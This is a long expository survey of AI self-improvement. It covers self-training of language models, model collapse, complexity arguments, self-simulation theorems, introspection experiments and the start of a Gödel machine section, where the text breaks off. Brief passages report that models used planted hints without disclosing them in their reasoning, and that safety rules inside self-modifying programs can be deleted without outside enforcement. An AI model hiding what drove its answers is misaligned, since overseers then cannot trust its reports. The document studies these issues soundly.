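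## Language models trained on their own reasoning

A model that answers a hard question by consulting copies of itself has to repeat the work the next time someone asks. Training could avoid this by teaching the model to immediately give the answers it had reached slowly. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games in this way, but the rules of Go determined who had won. Most questions people ask a language model have no such rules for judging the answer, so it is less clear that the model can learn anything from its own output.

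A theorem of information theory seems to rule it out. The data-processing inequality states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D),

where M is something unknown, D is the data a system has about it, Y is anything the system computes from that data, and I is the amount of information two things share. However long a model thinks, it can't end up with more information about the world than its data contained.

A system can have information without being able to use it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the example of factoring. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes some work, and no existing computer can factor a large enough number. A language model may likewise contain an answer that it rarely produces.

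### Majority voting

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In majority voting, the model answers the question several times, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent answers is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

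10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.32. Voting makes the model more likely to give whichever answer it already favours. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model would score 50% with or without voting.

The five answers are independent here because the model draws each one separately. The shared mistakes that cause problems in a tree of copies appear instead as questions the model usually gets wrong.

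Voting works better when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. If a model solves a sum correctly 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the most common answer across enough attempts will nearly always be right. In 2022, researchers at Google found that voting raised the score of their model PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

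A second Google team then used distillation to train PaLM on the reasoning that led to its own winning answers. The vote served as the verifier, and the team didn't tell the model which answers were correct. After training, PaLM scored 73.5% with a single answer, nearly matching its earlier score with voting.

### Solutions, ratings and self-set problems

Other methods differ mainly in how they decide which answers to learn from. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which uses a list of correct answers:

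1. The model sees a few worked examples and reasons its way through a large set of questions.
2. The method keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. Where the model was wrong, it sees the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
4. The original model trains on all the successful reasoning, and the process repeats with the improved version.

Training on its own reasoning raised the score of a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from 36.6% to 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Training the same model on the correct answers alone produced a score of 60.0%. The model wrote the reasoning, but people supplied the answers used to check it. This check is imperfect because bad reasoning can still lead to a correct answer by luck.

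A model can also grade its own answers. In *RSI-LLM*, Ishizaki describes the "self-rewarding" method that Weizhe Yuan and colleagues published in 2024. The model writes new prompts, answers each one several times, and scores its answers. It then trains to prefer its highest-scoring answers over its lowest-scoring ones, and the next version repeats the process. Between the first version and the third, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. However, the judge was a language model, and such judges tend to prefer longer answers. The model's answers had more than doubled in length. Ishizaki proposed running a similar loop without people, but lacked the computing power to do the training.

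In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model set its own problems as well as solve them. It wrote short Python programs and turned them into puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or reconstructing a program from examples. Running the code checked each solution. The model got no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solved, and otherwise got more reward for harder ones. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths tests that it hadn't trained on. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

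Later work shows how much the code execution matters. R-Zero (August 2025) has one model set maths problems and another solve them, and majority votes replace an external check. The models improved at first, but the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems got harder. SPICE (October 2025) instead has the model base its problems on real documents, which provide outside facts.

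### Sharpening

The most puzzling of these gains are the ones that models make without a list of answers or a computer to check them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain them as "sharpening". They start with a self-reward, which is any score that a model can give its own answers. A sharpened model is one that gives the answer with the highest score:

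answer to x ≈ the y that maximises r(y | x).

The simplest self-reward is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. A model needs training to give its own most probable answer because it produces text one piece at a time. Suppose it begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", it is equally likely to continue in two ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. After "B", it continues in the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most probable next piece starts with "A" and therefore doesn't produce the 36% answer.

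Computing the probability of a given long answer is easy, but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard. Sharpening takes advantage of this difference by having the model generate many answers, score them, and train on the best, so that it no longer needs to search.

Huang and colleagues tested choosing the most probable of up to 50 answers, using seven models and six tasks. This always did better than picking one answer at random, but sometimes failed to beat building an answer from the most probable piece of text at each step. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 answers. Sometimes more answers made the results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because short answers, which have higher probabilities, left out useful reasoning.

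Two small models were then trained on the selected answers. Accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on a set of harder maths problems, but by less than 2% on GSM8K. These are relative gains, so a rise of 19% would take a model from 40% to about 48%. They also come from the best version saved during training, so they probably overstate the method's benefit.

Sharpening can only find answers that the model has some chance of producing. An answer that it gives once in 10,000 attempts takes about 10,000 attempts to appear. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to the answer's rarity, although a learner that explores deliberately can sometimes avoid this in simplified models with a convenient structure.

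### The generation-verification gap

Sharpening needs a self-reward that favours correct answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how well a model's judgement does this. Their generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all its answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Training on the accepted answers should raise the model's accuracy by about that much, minus whatever the training fails to pass on. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

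A common and fair summary of this is that a model improves to the extent that it judges answers better than it produces them. Strictly, the gap depends on whether the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so even a mediocre judge can help.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of models. The smallest models had no gap on maths problems, even though they solved some correctly. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. The table shows results for the Qwen-2 family on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles, with gaps in percentage points.

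| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87% | 0.04 | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09% | 0.79 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45% | 0.28 | 8.82% | 16.99 |

Trivia questions show almost no gap for models of any size. If you don't know the capital of a country, thinking about your guess won't tell you whether it is right. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model benefited from this. The solutions it accepted were correct nearly three times as often as its solutions overall. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen many examples of maths being checked during training, but very few of sudoku being checked.

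The gains also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, in models with 7 billion parameters as well as those with 72 billion. The two smaller models they trained improved by more than the gap predicted, but the extra improvement came from learning to write answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning.

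When a model can no longer judge answers better than it produces them, a different model can still provide better judgments. Stronger models were better at picking out the right answers of weaker ones, while weak judges often couldn't help a stronger model. A model that judges only its own answers loses this advantage, because its mistakes become harder to detect as it improves.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

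These results suggest that self-training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. One way to check is to measure pass@k, the number of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. After several rounds of self-training, Song and colleagues' model solved more problems than before when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. It had become more consistent but had lost some rare correct answers.

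In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for verified correct answers. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but when each model had hundreds of attempts, the original models often solved more of the problems. Training on a stronger model's reasoning did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

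In other experiments, models gained new abilities. In May 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles it had failed on every attempt before training. In September 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. It learned to apply combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two.

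In the 2026 results, RLM-27B, the model that learned to pass tasks to fresh copies of itself, improved through its own trial and error, but suggestions from a stronger model helped more.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a problem takes three steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 73% of the time. Measured by pass@1,000, it has gained little, but anyone who uses it would call this a new ability. The improved model can also attempt longer problems that were out of reach before, if something can check the results.

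### The argument from algorithmic complexity

A more general argument would rule out this kind of progress for any program. It relies on algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity, the shortest-program measure from Mahoney's proof. K(x) stands for the complexity of a text x in bits. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post, quotes an argument from a Twitter user called atroyn, which comes down to this:

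1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly.
2. A program that predicts more of the world must have greater complexity.
3. A program cannot write another program of greater complexity than its own.
4. Therefore no program can write a more intelligent one.

The third step is nearly true and has a long history. *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 mailing-list post, lists it among the arguments against recursive self-improvement. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a reply by Peter de Blanc, who described a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number each time. The machine has infinitely many different descendants, but there are only finitely many programs up to any given length, so some descendants must be more complex than the first machine.

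The exact bound therefore needs more terms. If program p reads input d and writes x at step t, then roughly

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + log₂ t + c,

where c is a fixed constant. The reasoning is the same as Mahoney's, since p, d and t together are enough to reproduce x. For a program that runs for 10^30 steps, the time adds only about 100 bits. A billion bits of observations can add a billion. The same 2008 mailing-list post estimates that people can learn about 10^9 bits of knowledge from only 10^7 bits of genetic information, so nearly all of that knowledge must come from outside the genes.

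Most of the people who replied to atroyn disputed the second step. One commenter imagined two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them, while the second uses the equation for a parabola. The second program is simpler and more accurate. In an earlier thread, *does kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self improving*, a commenter pointed out that AlphaGo is much less complex than a human mind but better at Go than almost anyone.

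In *A Formula for Intelligence*, Kurzweil describes a short chess procedure that considers every legal move, then every reply, and so on to the end of the game, before working backwards to find the best move. Because chess is finite, the procedure plays perfectly, and no program can do better, however complex. But it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move, so in practice its play is limited by time rather than complexity.

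One commenter defended a narrower version of the argument, saying that if a program is the simplest one that predicts as well as it does, any better predictor must be at least as complex. Another replied that most programs aren't the simplest of their kind, and that the first human-written version of an AI probably wouldn't be either.

*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, explains that a program's complexity limits its ability, because no program can correctly determine whether each program much more complex than itself will eventually stop. But the essay argues that adding complexity doesn't necessarily add ability. Filling a program's memory with random bits, for example, greatly increases its complexity without making the program more capable.

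The argument holds for new facts, which must come from outside the model, as Mahoney's result implies. Song and colleagues found a similar limit on trivia questions, where having models check their own answers hardly helped.

### Benthall's limits on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also starts from prediction. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simple model of an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, but only linearly when recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence.

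Benthall then argues that prediction is very difficult for an agent to improve by itself. An agent that predicts by Bayes' rule can do better in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but without evidence it has no way to choose them intelligently.
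- It can use better data, but it has to get them from outside.

The first two limits are real, but they may be very far away. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for most interesting problems, so there is a lot of room for better approximations. AlphaGo Zero, given only the rules of Go, went from random to superhuman play through better calculation alone. The other two limits depend on how one defines self-improvement. Benthall says an agent can't collect data purely autonomously, because it has to interact with the world. By that standard, an AI that improved by designing and running its own experiments would not count as self-improving.

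He says the argument isn't decisive. It supports the more modest conclusion that an agent trying to predict better will mainly need faster hardware and better data. How fast the agent could improve would then depend on how hard these are to get.

### Model collapse

Language models can get worse, not just stop improving, when each is trained on text written by the one before. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues called this deterioration model collapse. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the models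 deteriorated only slightly.

Zenil and colleagues explain the mathematics. If a successor R trains to imitate a model Q, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is a fixed amount of unpredictability in Q's output, and D measures how far R differs from Q. The error is smallest when R equals Q. Perfect imitation changes nothing, and with a limited number of samples the imitation is not perfect. Rare outputs may fail to appear in the sample, and then the next model never learns them. In a simple version where each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last, diversity shrinks by an average factor of 1 − 1/N each time. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% remains after 100 generations.

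The cure doesn't require much outside data. Suppose that in generation t a fraction α of the training data comes from the real world and the rest from the current model. The model's remaining error is its original error multiplied by (1 − α) for every generation so far. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 generations, although the share of real data is by then down to 1%. But if α shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. What matters is whether the fractions add up to infinity. (These figures ignore sampling errors, so each generation also needs enough samples.)

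Most self-training does more than imitate the model's own output. STaR discards reasoning that leads to wrong answers, and *Absolute Zero* runs code to check the model's answers. Zenil and colleagues accept that game rules, proof checkers and measurements of a program's speed can make a self-training loop productive, even when the model generates nearly all of its own training data. They object only to loops in which the same model supplies the examples, the goal and the judgement.

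This makes the paper's conclusion weaker than its subtitle, which says that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". The paper uses that term for building and testing explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal theories, even when a neural network does it. Current AI systems already write and test programs, so the paper describes two recent ones, Fable and Astra, as better but still limited candidates.

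Their experiment compared 26 versions of language models, asked to predict sequences of digits, with a simple method that counts how often each digit has appeared. An ideal predictor that gave this method a weight of 10% could never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median was 36.5. This is evidence that these models don't predict like the theoretical ideal, but the experiment didn't test whether they can improve by training on answers that something else has checked.

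Zenil and colleagues are more persuasive about what happens when the judge also has to improve. A win at chess means the same thing however strong the players become. But a system trying to improve at science has to choose what to measure and which experiments would distinguish two theories, and it may choose wrongly. If it also trains its own judge, its scores can rise without its answers improving, because the system and the judge increasingly agree.

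## Language models that predict their own behaviour

How well a model can judge its own answers limits how much it gains from training on them. In *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, Jiang Zhang, Bing Yuan and Qian Zhang make the stronger claim that self-simulation allows recursive self-improvement, and that a system can't keep improving without human help unless it can simulate itself.

The argument for the claim uses theorems about programs. Separate studies have measured how well language models predict their own behaviour, and the results show how far current models are from meeting the requirement.

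### Von Neumann's threshold

Most machines make things that are simpler than themselves. A factory that makes screws is far more complicated than a screw. But the descendants of living things can be as complicated as their ancestors, or more so.

Von Neumann thought that below a critical size, an automaton can build only simpler automata, so a line of machines building machines degenerates. Above that size, it can build automata at least as complex as itself. He called the quantity "complication" and admitted that he couldn't define it, but he described it as "the potentiality to do things", so he didn't mean the number of parts. The name "complexity threshold" comes from Zhang, Yuan and Zhang.

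He connected the threshold with self-reproduction. His self-reproducing machine has three parts, a constructor, a copier and a controller, along with a blueprint for them. It doesn't degenerate, but perfect copying doesn't produce anything more complex. For that he needed a fourth part, which does a job unrelated to reproduction. A random error in the blueprint for the first three parts usually leaves the offspring sterile. An error that affects only the fourth part produces a changed machine that can still reproduce and pass the change on. If the change helps the machine survive, its descendants spread. The machines can therefore become more capable without any process that works out which changes would help.

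### Simulate, evaluate, modify

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang replace the constructor with a simulator. Their program, which they call ω, contains its own text and runs three procedures:

1. The simulator f_T runs ω for at most T steps and records what happens.
2. The evaluator V turns the record into a verdict, such as a score.
3. The modifier M uses the verdict to write a changed version of the text.

The changed version then does the same to itself, producing a sequence of programs S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Such a program exists because Kleene's theorem guarantees an ω that behaves like M(V(f_T(ω))).

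The theorem doesn't guarantee that the evaluator V is any good. If V gives high scores to bad programs, each version may be worse than the last.

It is also unclear what the evaluator would learn from a record of the program simulating itself. To learn anything useful, the program has to run a changed copy on some other task. M and V may call the simulator to test modified versions this way and keep those that score well, but running the copies directly would take fewer steps.

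### What the theorems prove

The appendices contain two theorems that matter most here. According to the completeness theorem, a program of this kind can reach any text whatever through a finite series of changes, and every program along the way can still simulate and modify itself. No part of the program is out of bounds, including the evaluator and the simulator. The proof goes as follows:

1. Use an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that counts through all possible strings, shortest first, storing each one in a spare part of the program.
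2. After finitely many steps, the program is storing the target text.
3. Switch to a modifier that outputs the target text, and run it.

The simulation does not affect this process, because the evaluator accepts whatever it finds. The counting would also take too long to be practical, since there are about 10^301 strings shorter than 1,000 bits.

The proof also has a gap. Under Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's definitions, a program's current evaluator and modifier determine its next version, so a program whose modifier returns the text unchanged will stay the same forever. The proof avoids this by inserting new modifiers whenever it needs them. It therefore shows only that, for any text, some modifier can reach it, which is weaker than the theorem as stated.

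This weaker result still supports the paper's warning. For any safety rule written into the program's text, some modifier would delete it, so the text alone can't guarantee that the rule will survive, and something outside the program has to enforce it.

The necessity theorem runs in the other direction, from self-modification to the structure a system must have. It applies to finite systems and makes two assumptions:

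- The system is self-contained, which means that nothing outside supplies it with its own code.
- The system is capable of complete directed self-modification. For any part of its text and any new content, it can work out that change and carry it out, leave the rest alone, and remain able to make further changes. "Directed" excludes random mutations and edits by outsiders.

The proof is short:

1. Ask the system for the edit that changes nothing. To carry it out, it has to output its whole text, so it must be able to produce a complete description of itself.
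2. A finite text can't contain a literal copy of itself as a smaller part. The system must therefore store a description from which it can generate the whole.
3. So it has a body, a description of the body, and an interpreter that expands the description, much as a quine does.

This shows that the system can describe itself, but not that it simulates or evaluates itself. A quine with a built-in text editor would satisfy all three steps. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that the system must have their "standard form", which by definition includes a simulator, but their proof never shows that the system has one.

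A third theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, so V judges only a limited run. The appendices also show that if V accepts only changes mathematically proven to help, the construction becomes equivalent to the Gödel machine, an earlier design for a self-improving program.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture from these results that there is an "introspection threshold", a level of complexity at which a system can simulate and evaluate itself well enough to direct its own changes. A system above the threshold could keep improving without people, while one below it would modify itself blindly and so stall or get worse. They acknowledge that the theorems don't guarantee steady improvement for every choice of evaluator and modifier, and leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

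The necessity theorem can't support this conjecture, because the theorem concerns a much more demanding ability than improvement. A system can get better without being able to change every part of itself. AlphaGo Zero, for example, improved without access to its own learning algorithm. People have improved their reasoning with writing and arithmetic, although they can't edit their neurons.

The self-containment assumption also excludes many programs, such as one that reads its source code from a disk, even if it can edit itself as well as a quine can. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reply, correctly, that such a program depends on external scaffolding, but depending on a disk doesn't limit how much the program can improve.

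Evolution is the best evidence that changes needn't be directed. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria were still getting better at competing with their ancestors, though none had predicted the effects of a mutation or chosen to keep it. One population had also evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do.

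Bacteria carry a description of themselves in their DNA, along with the machinery to read and copy it, so evolution is consistent with von Neumann's threshold. Evolution is evidence only against the requirement that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang added when they replaced self-reproduction with self-simulation. They say that random mutation belongs to von Neumann's degenerative regime, but when they describe his machine, they say that automata above the threshold become more complex through random mutation.

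They could answer that evolution is slow and relies on the environment to decide which changes survive, whereas a fully autonomous system would have to decide for itself. That is a reasonable claim about autonomy, and perhaps about speed. But such a system needs a reliable way to judge its changes, and simulating itself only gives it results to evaluate.

### Where the self ends

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that no one has shown that a current language model has crossed the threshold. One reason they give is that a model can't inspect its own weights while it is running.

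Wanpeng Xie argues in *Dalek* that nobody can say whether an AI agent "modifies itself" until someone has specified what counts as part of the agent. The paper's analysis is about the model itself. An agent also runs with memory, tools and the code that calls the model, and developers don't agree on which of these belong to the agent.

In Xie's own design, the language model is one replaceable part of a larger machine. The machine keeps a description of its parts, adds new parts to that description, and copies the description to its offspring, all without simulating itself. But the language model in his experiments is an outside service, and the decisions about what to change and whether the result is good come from people or other outside sources.

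Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that an agent's self-description must cover everything the agent might later change, so an agent that rewrites its code but not its model is only partly self-modifying. They say that a description that includes the model can only be approximate, because the model's weights are numerical.

That last point doesn't hold for a digital computer, which stores weights as exact strings of bits. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a 140-gigabyte file, and an agent can copy the file perfectly without reading it, as von Neumann's copier did with the blueprint. Reading the weights is harder. Even at one token per weight, they would fill GPT-5's context window over 250,000 times, and nobody knows how to predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights.

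Xie suggests that in the future, a model's training data and procedure could serve as its description instead. Training would produce the weights from that description, as a compiler produces a program from source code. A system could then change the training procedure and see how the new model performed, without knowing what any particular weight does.

### Predicting the second letter of an answer

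Instead of full self-simulation, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang look for four abilities in current models. A system should be able to model its own processing, use that self-model to predict what it would do, compare its predictions with what happens, and change itself accordingly. Researchers have tested self-prediction in some detail.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a prompt might ask for the next item in a list of animals, and the model had to predict the second letter of its answer. Other questions asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the actual prompt and checked the prediction.

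Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. After OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts that it hadn't trained on.

The main experiment tested whether a model has information about itself that another model can't learn from its behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples contained everything relevant, the second model should have predicted the first just as accurately. But Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting itself than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

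In another experiment, further training changed a model's behaviour without including any questions about the model itself. The model's predictions of its own behaviour shifted to match.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may be simulating themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model could work out the answer internally by its usual process and then pick out the letter. This partial self-simulation would take little extra computation. They didn't test whether models do this.

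The hypothesis does fit the cases where prediction failed. Models struggled with questions about long outputs, such as stories. A model writes a story over hundreds or thousands of passes through its network, and it can't do all that computation in the few passes it has for an immediate prediction. The training also failed to improve performance on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

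### Whether models have privileged access

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can usually notice without observing your behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you say or do. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have something similar.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald are more doubtful in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They point out that a model might predict its own behaviour better than another model can simply because the two differ, for instance in their training data.

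To allow for this, they studied 21 models of varying similarity. They measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, and also asked the model which one was grammatical. If a model can introspect, its verbal answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. They found no such advantage.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song, Hu and Mahowald did not. The two groups also asked about different things.

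Another example is a model estimating its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly estimate its temperature. But a model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, so it may be judging by the kind of text it was asked for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, models are also no better at estimating their own temperature than another model's.

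The best evidence of self-knowledge comes from tasks where a model can't guess the answer from general knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices using random preferences. In a separate conversation, where they couldn't see those choices, the models then reported how much weight they gave to each feature of the options. Their reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the actual weights, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without this training. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation.

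The models may also have learned facts about their preferences during the training and later recalled them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* therefore sets a second condition for introspection besides privileged access. The model must carry out a computation about its own processing rather than retrieve a stored fact.

A self-model can be useful without meeting that condition. A model that has learned it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers can use a calculator, even if it has never observed itself multiplying.

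### Detecting planted concepts

Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He changed a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, and asked whether it noticed:

1. Record the activations that a concept produces, and subtract those that other words typically produce. What remains is a vector that represents the concept.
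2. Tell the model that a researcher may plant a thought in its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the activations while the model answers.

In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time. When Lindsey injected random vectors instead of concepts, the model detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

A model could pass this test by detecting that something was wrong without identifying what. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, reports that large open models could often detect interference even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept.

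*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how such detection works. By default, one group of features produces the answer "no". Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress that group, which allows the model to answer "yes". The models detected planted vectors at moderate rates, with no false alarms. The mechanism was absent from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

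Asking where a disturbance occurred gives a different result. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave models nine short sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked which it was. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

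| Stage of training (OLMo 3 32B) | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was therefore in the network long before the model could report it. The probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. These figures are for a strong disturbance applied at the first layer. When Rubin and colleagues applied it six layers later, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. They conclude that a model may find the sentence by detecting an obvious trace, so success doesn't show that it can inspect its own reasoning more generally.

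These disturbances are also artificial, and to improve itself a model would need to detect what happens when it reasons normally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes a step toward this by training models to report low-level signals inside their own networks. Some of the components that detect planted disturbances also helped report naturally occurring signals. But a model can report a signal accurately by relying on something that merely tends to accompany it. Training in which researchers changed the signals directly made this less common.

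### What self-knowledge is used for

None of these experiments used a model's self-predictions to decide how to improve that model. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe self-modification in current models as shallow, limited to code, and likely to stall within a few rounds.

Models have a kind of self-knowledge that helps in everyday use. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models are better at estimating whether they can answer a question correctly. In 2025, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found features inside a model that distinguish people and things it can recall facts about from those it can't. Changing these features changed how often the model made up facts. A model with reliable features of this kind can look up an answer or decline to give one instead of guessing.

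When the goal is to improve a model, there is usually a simpler way to get information about its behaviour than asking it to predict what it will do. Binder and colleagues' models correctly predicted their own answers about half the time, while the researchers got the actual answers by running the models. Sharpening uses a model's probabilities without asking the model to describe them, and *Absolute Zero* estimates a problem's difficulty by having the model attempt it.

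Self-prediction would be more useful if it took much less compute than running the model. Suppose a laboratory wants to find which of 10,000 problems a model solves only some of the time, because those are the most useful for training. Sixteen attempts at each would require 160,000 full solutions, while a model that could predict its own success rate would need only 10,000 short answers. But self-prediction would save the most compute on long solutions, and Binder and colleagues' models had trouble predicting their own long outputs.

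Asking a model why it failed might also suggest what to fix, if its explanations were reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. People make this kind of mistake too. In classic psychology experiments, they confidently gave reasons that had played no part in their choices.

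Robots provide a clearer example of a self-model that helps a machine improve. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) mentions several robots that learn models of their own bodies and keep correcting them with sensor data. One of these, a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues built in 2006, worked out the arrangement of its parts by moving and measuring the results, then used this model to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new gait. The robot had all four abilities that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang look for, but its self-model covered only its body, not the program that did the planning.

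## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

The four-legged robot ran its self-model to predict how a planned movement would turn out. A system can also prove facts about a description of itself instead of running it, and one proof can cover more cases than a computer could ever simulate.

Suppose a program sorts lists of 64 numbers, each 32 bits long. A list has 64 × 32 = 2,048 bits, so there are 2^2,048 possible lists, or about 3 × 10^616, and no computer could try them all. But suppose the program takes each number in turn and inserts it in the right place among those it has already sorted. A short induction covers every list:

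1. After the first step, the sorted part contains one number, so it is in order.
2. If the sorted part is in order after some step, inserting the next number between the smaller ones and the larger ones leaves it in order.
3. So after 64 steps the whole list is in order.

The proof would be no longer if the list had a million numbers. This is why Perplexed, the forum commenter, preferred proof to simulation for checking a successor. The premise that a simulation takes at least as long as the original also doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof about a process can be much shorter than the process.

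### How the machine works

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its software has two parts that share the computer's time. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher looks for useful changes to any of the software, including the proof searcher itself. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a set of axioms. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the initial software is, which events bring rewards or costs, and what the designers know about the environment.
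2. Another axiom states the goal. Usually this is to maximise the utility u, the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.
3. The proof searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs. They can add a line only if it is an axiom, a recorded observation of the machine's memory, or a consequence of earlier lines. They can also propose a rewrite.
4. The search succeeds when a proof ends with the target theorem, which states that, at some time t,

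   u(rewrite at t) > u(carry on without rewriting at t).

5. If t has not already passed, the machine waits until then and carries out the rewrite, which may replace all of its software.

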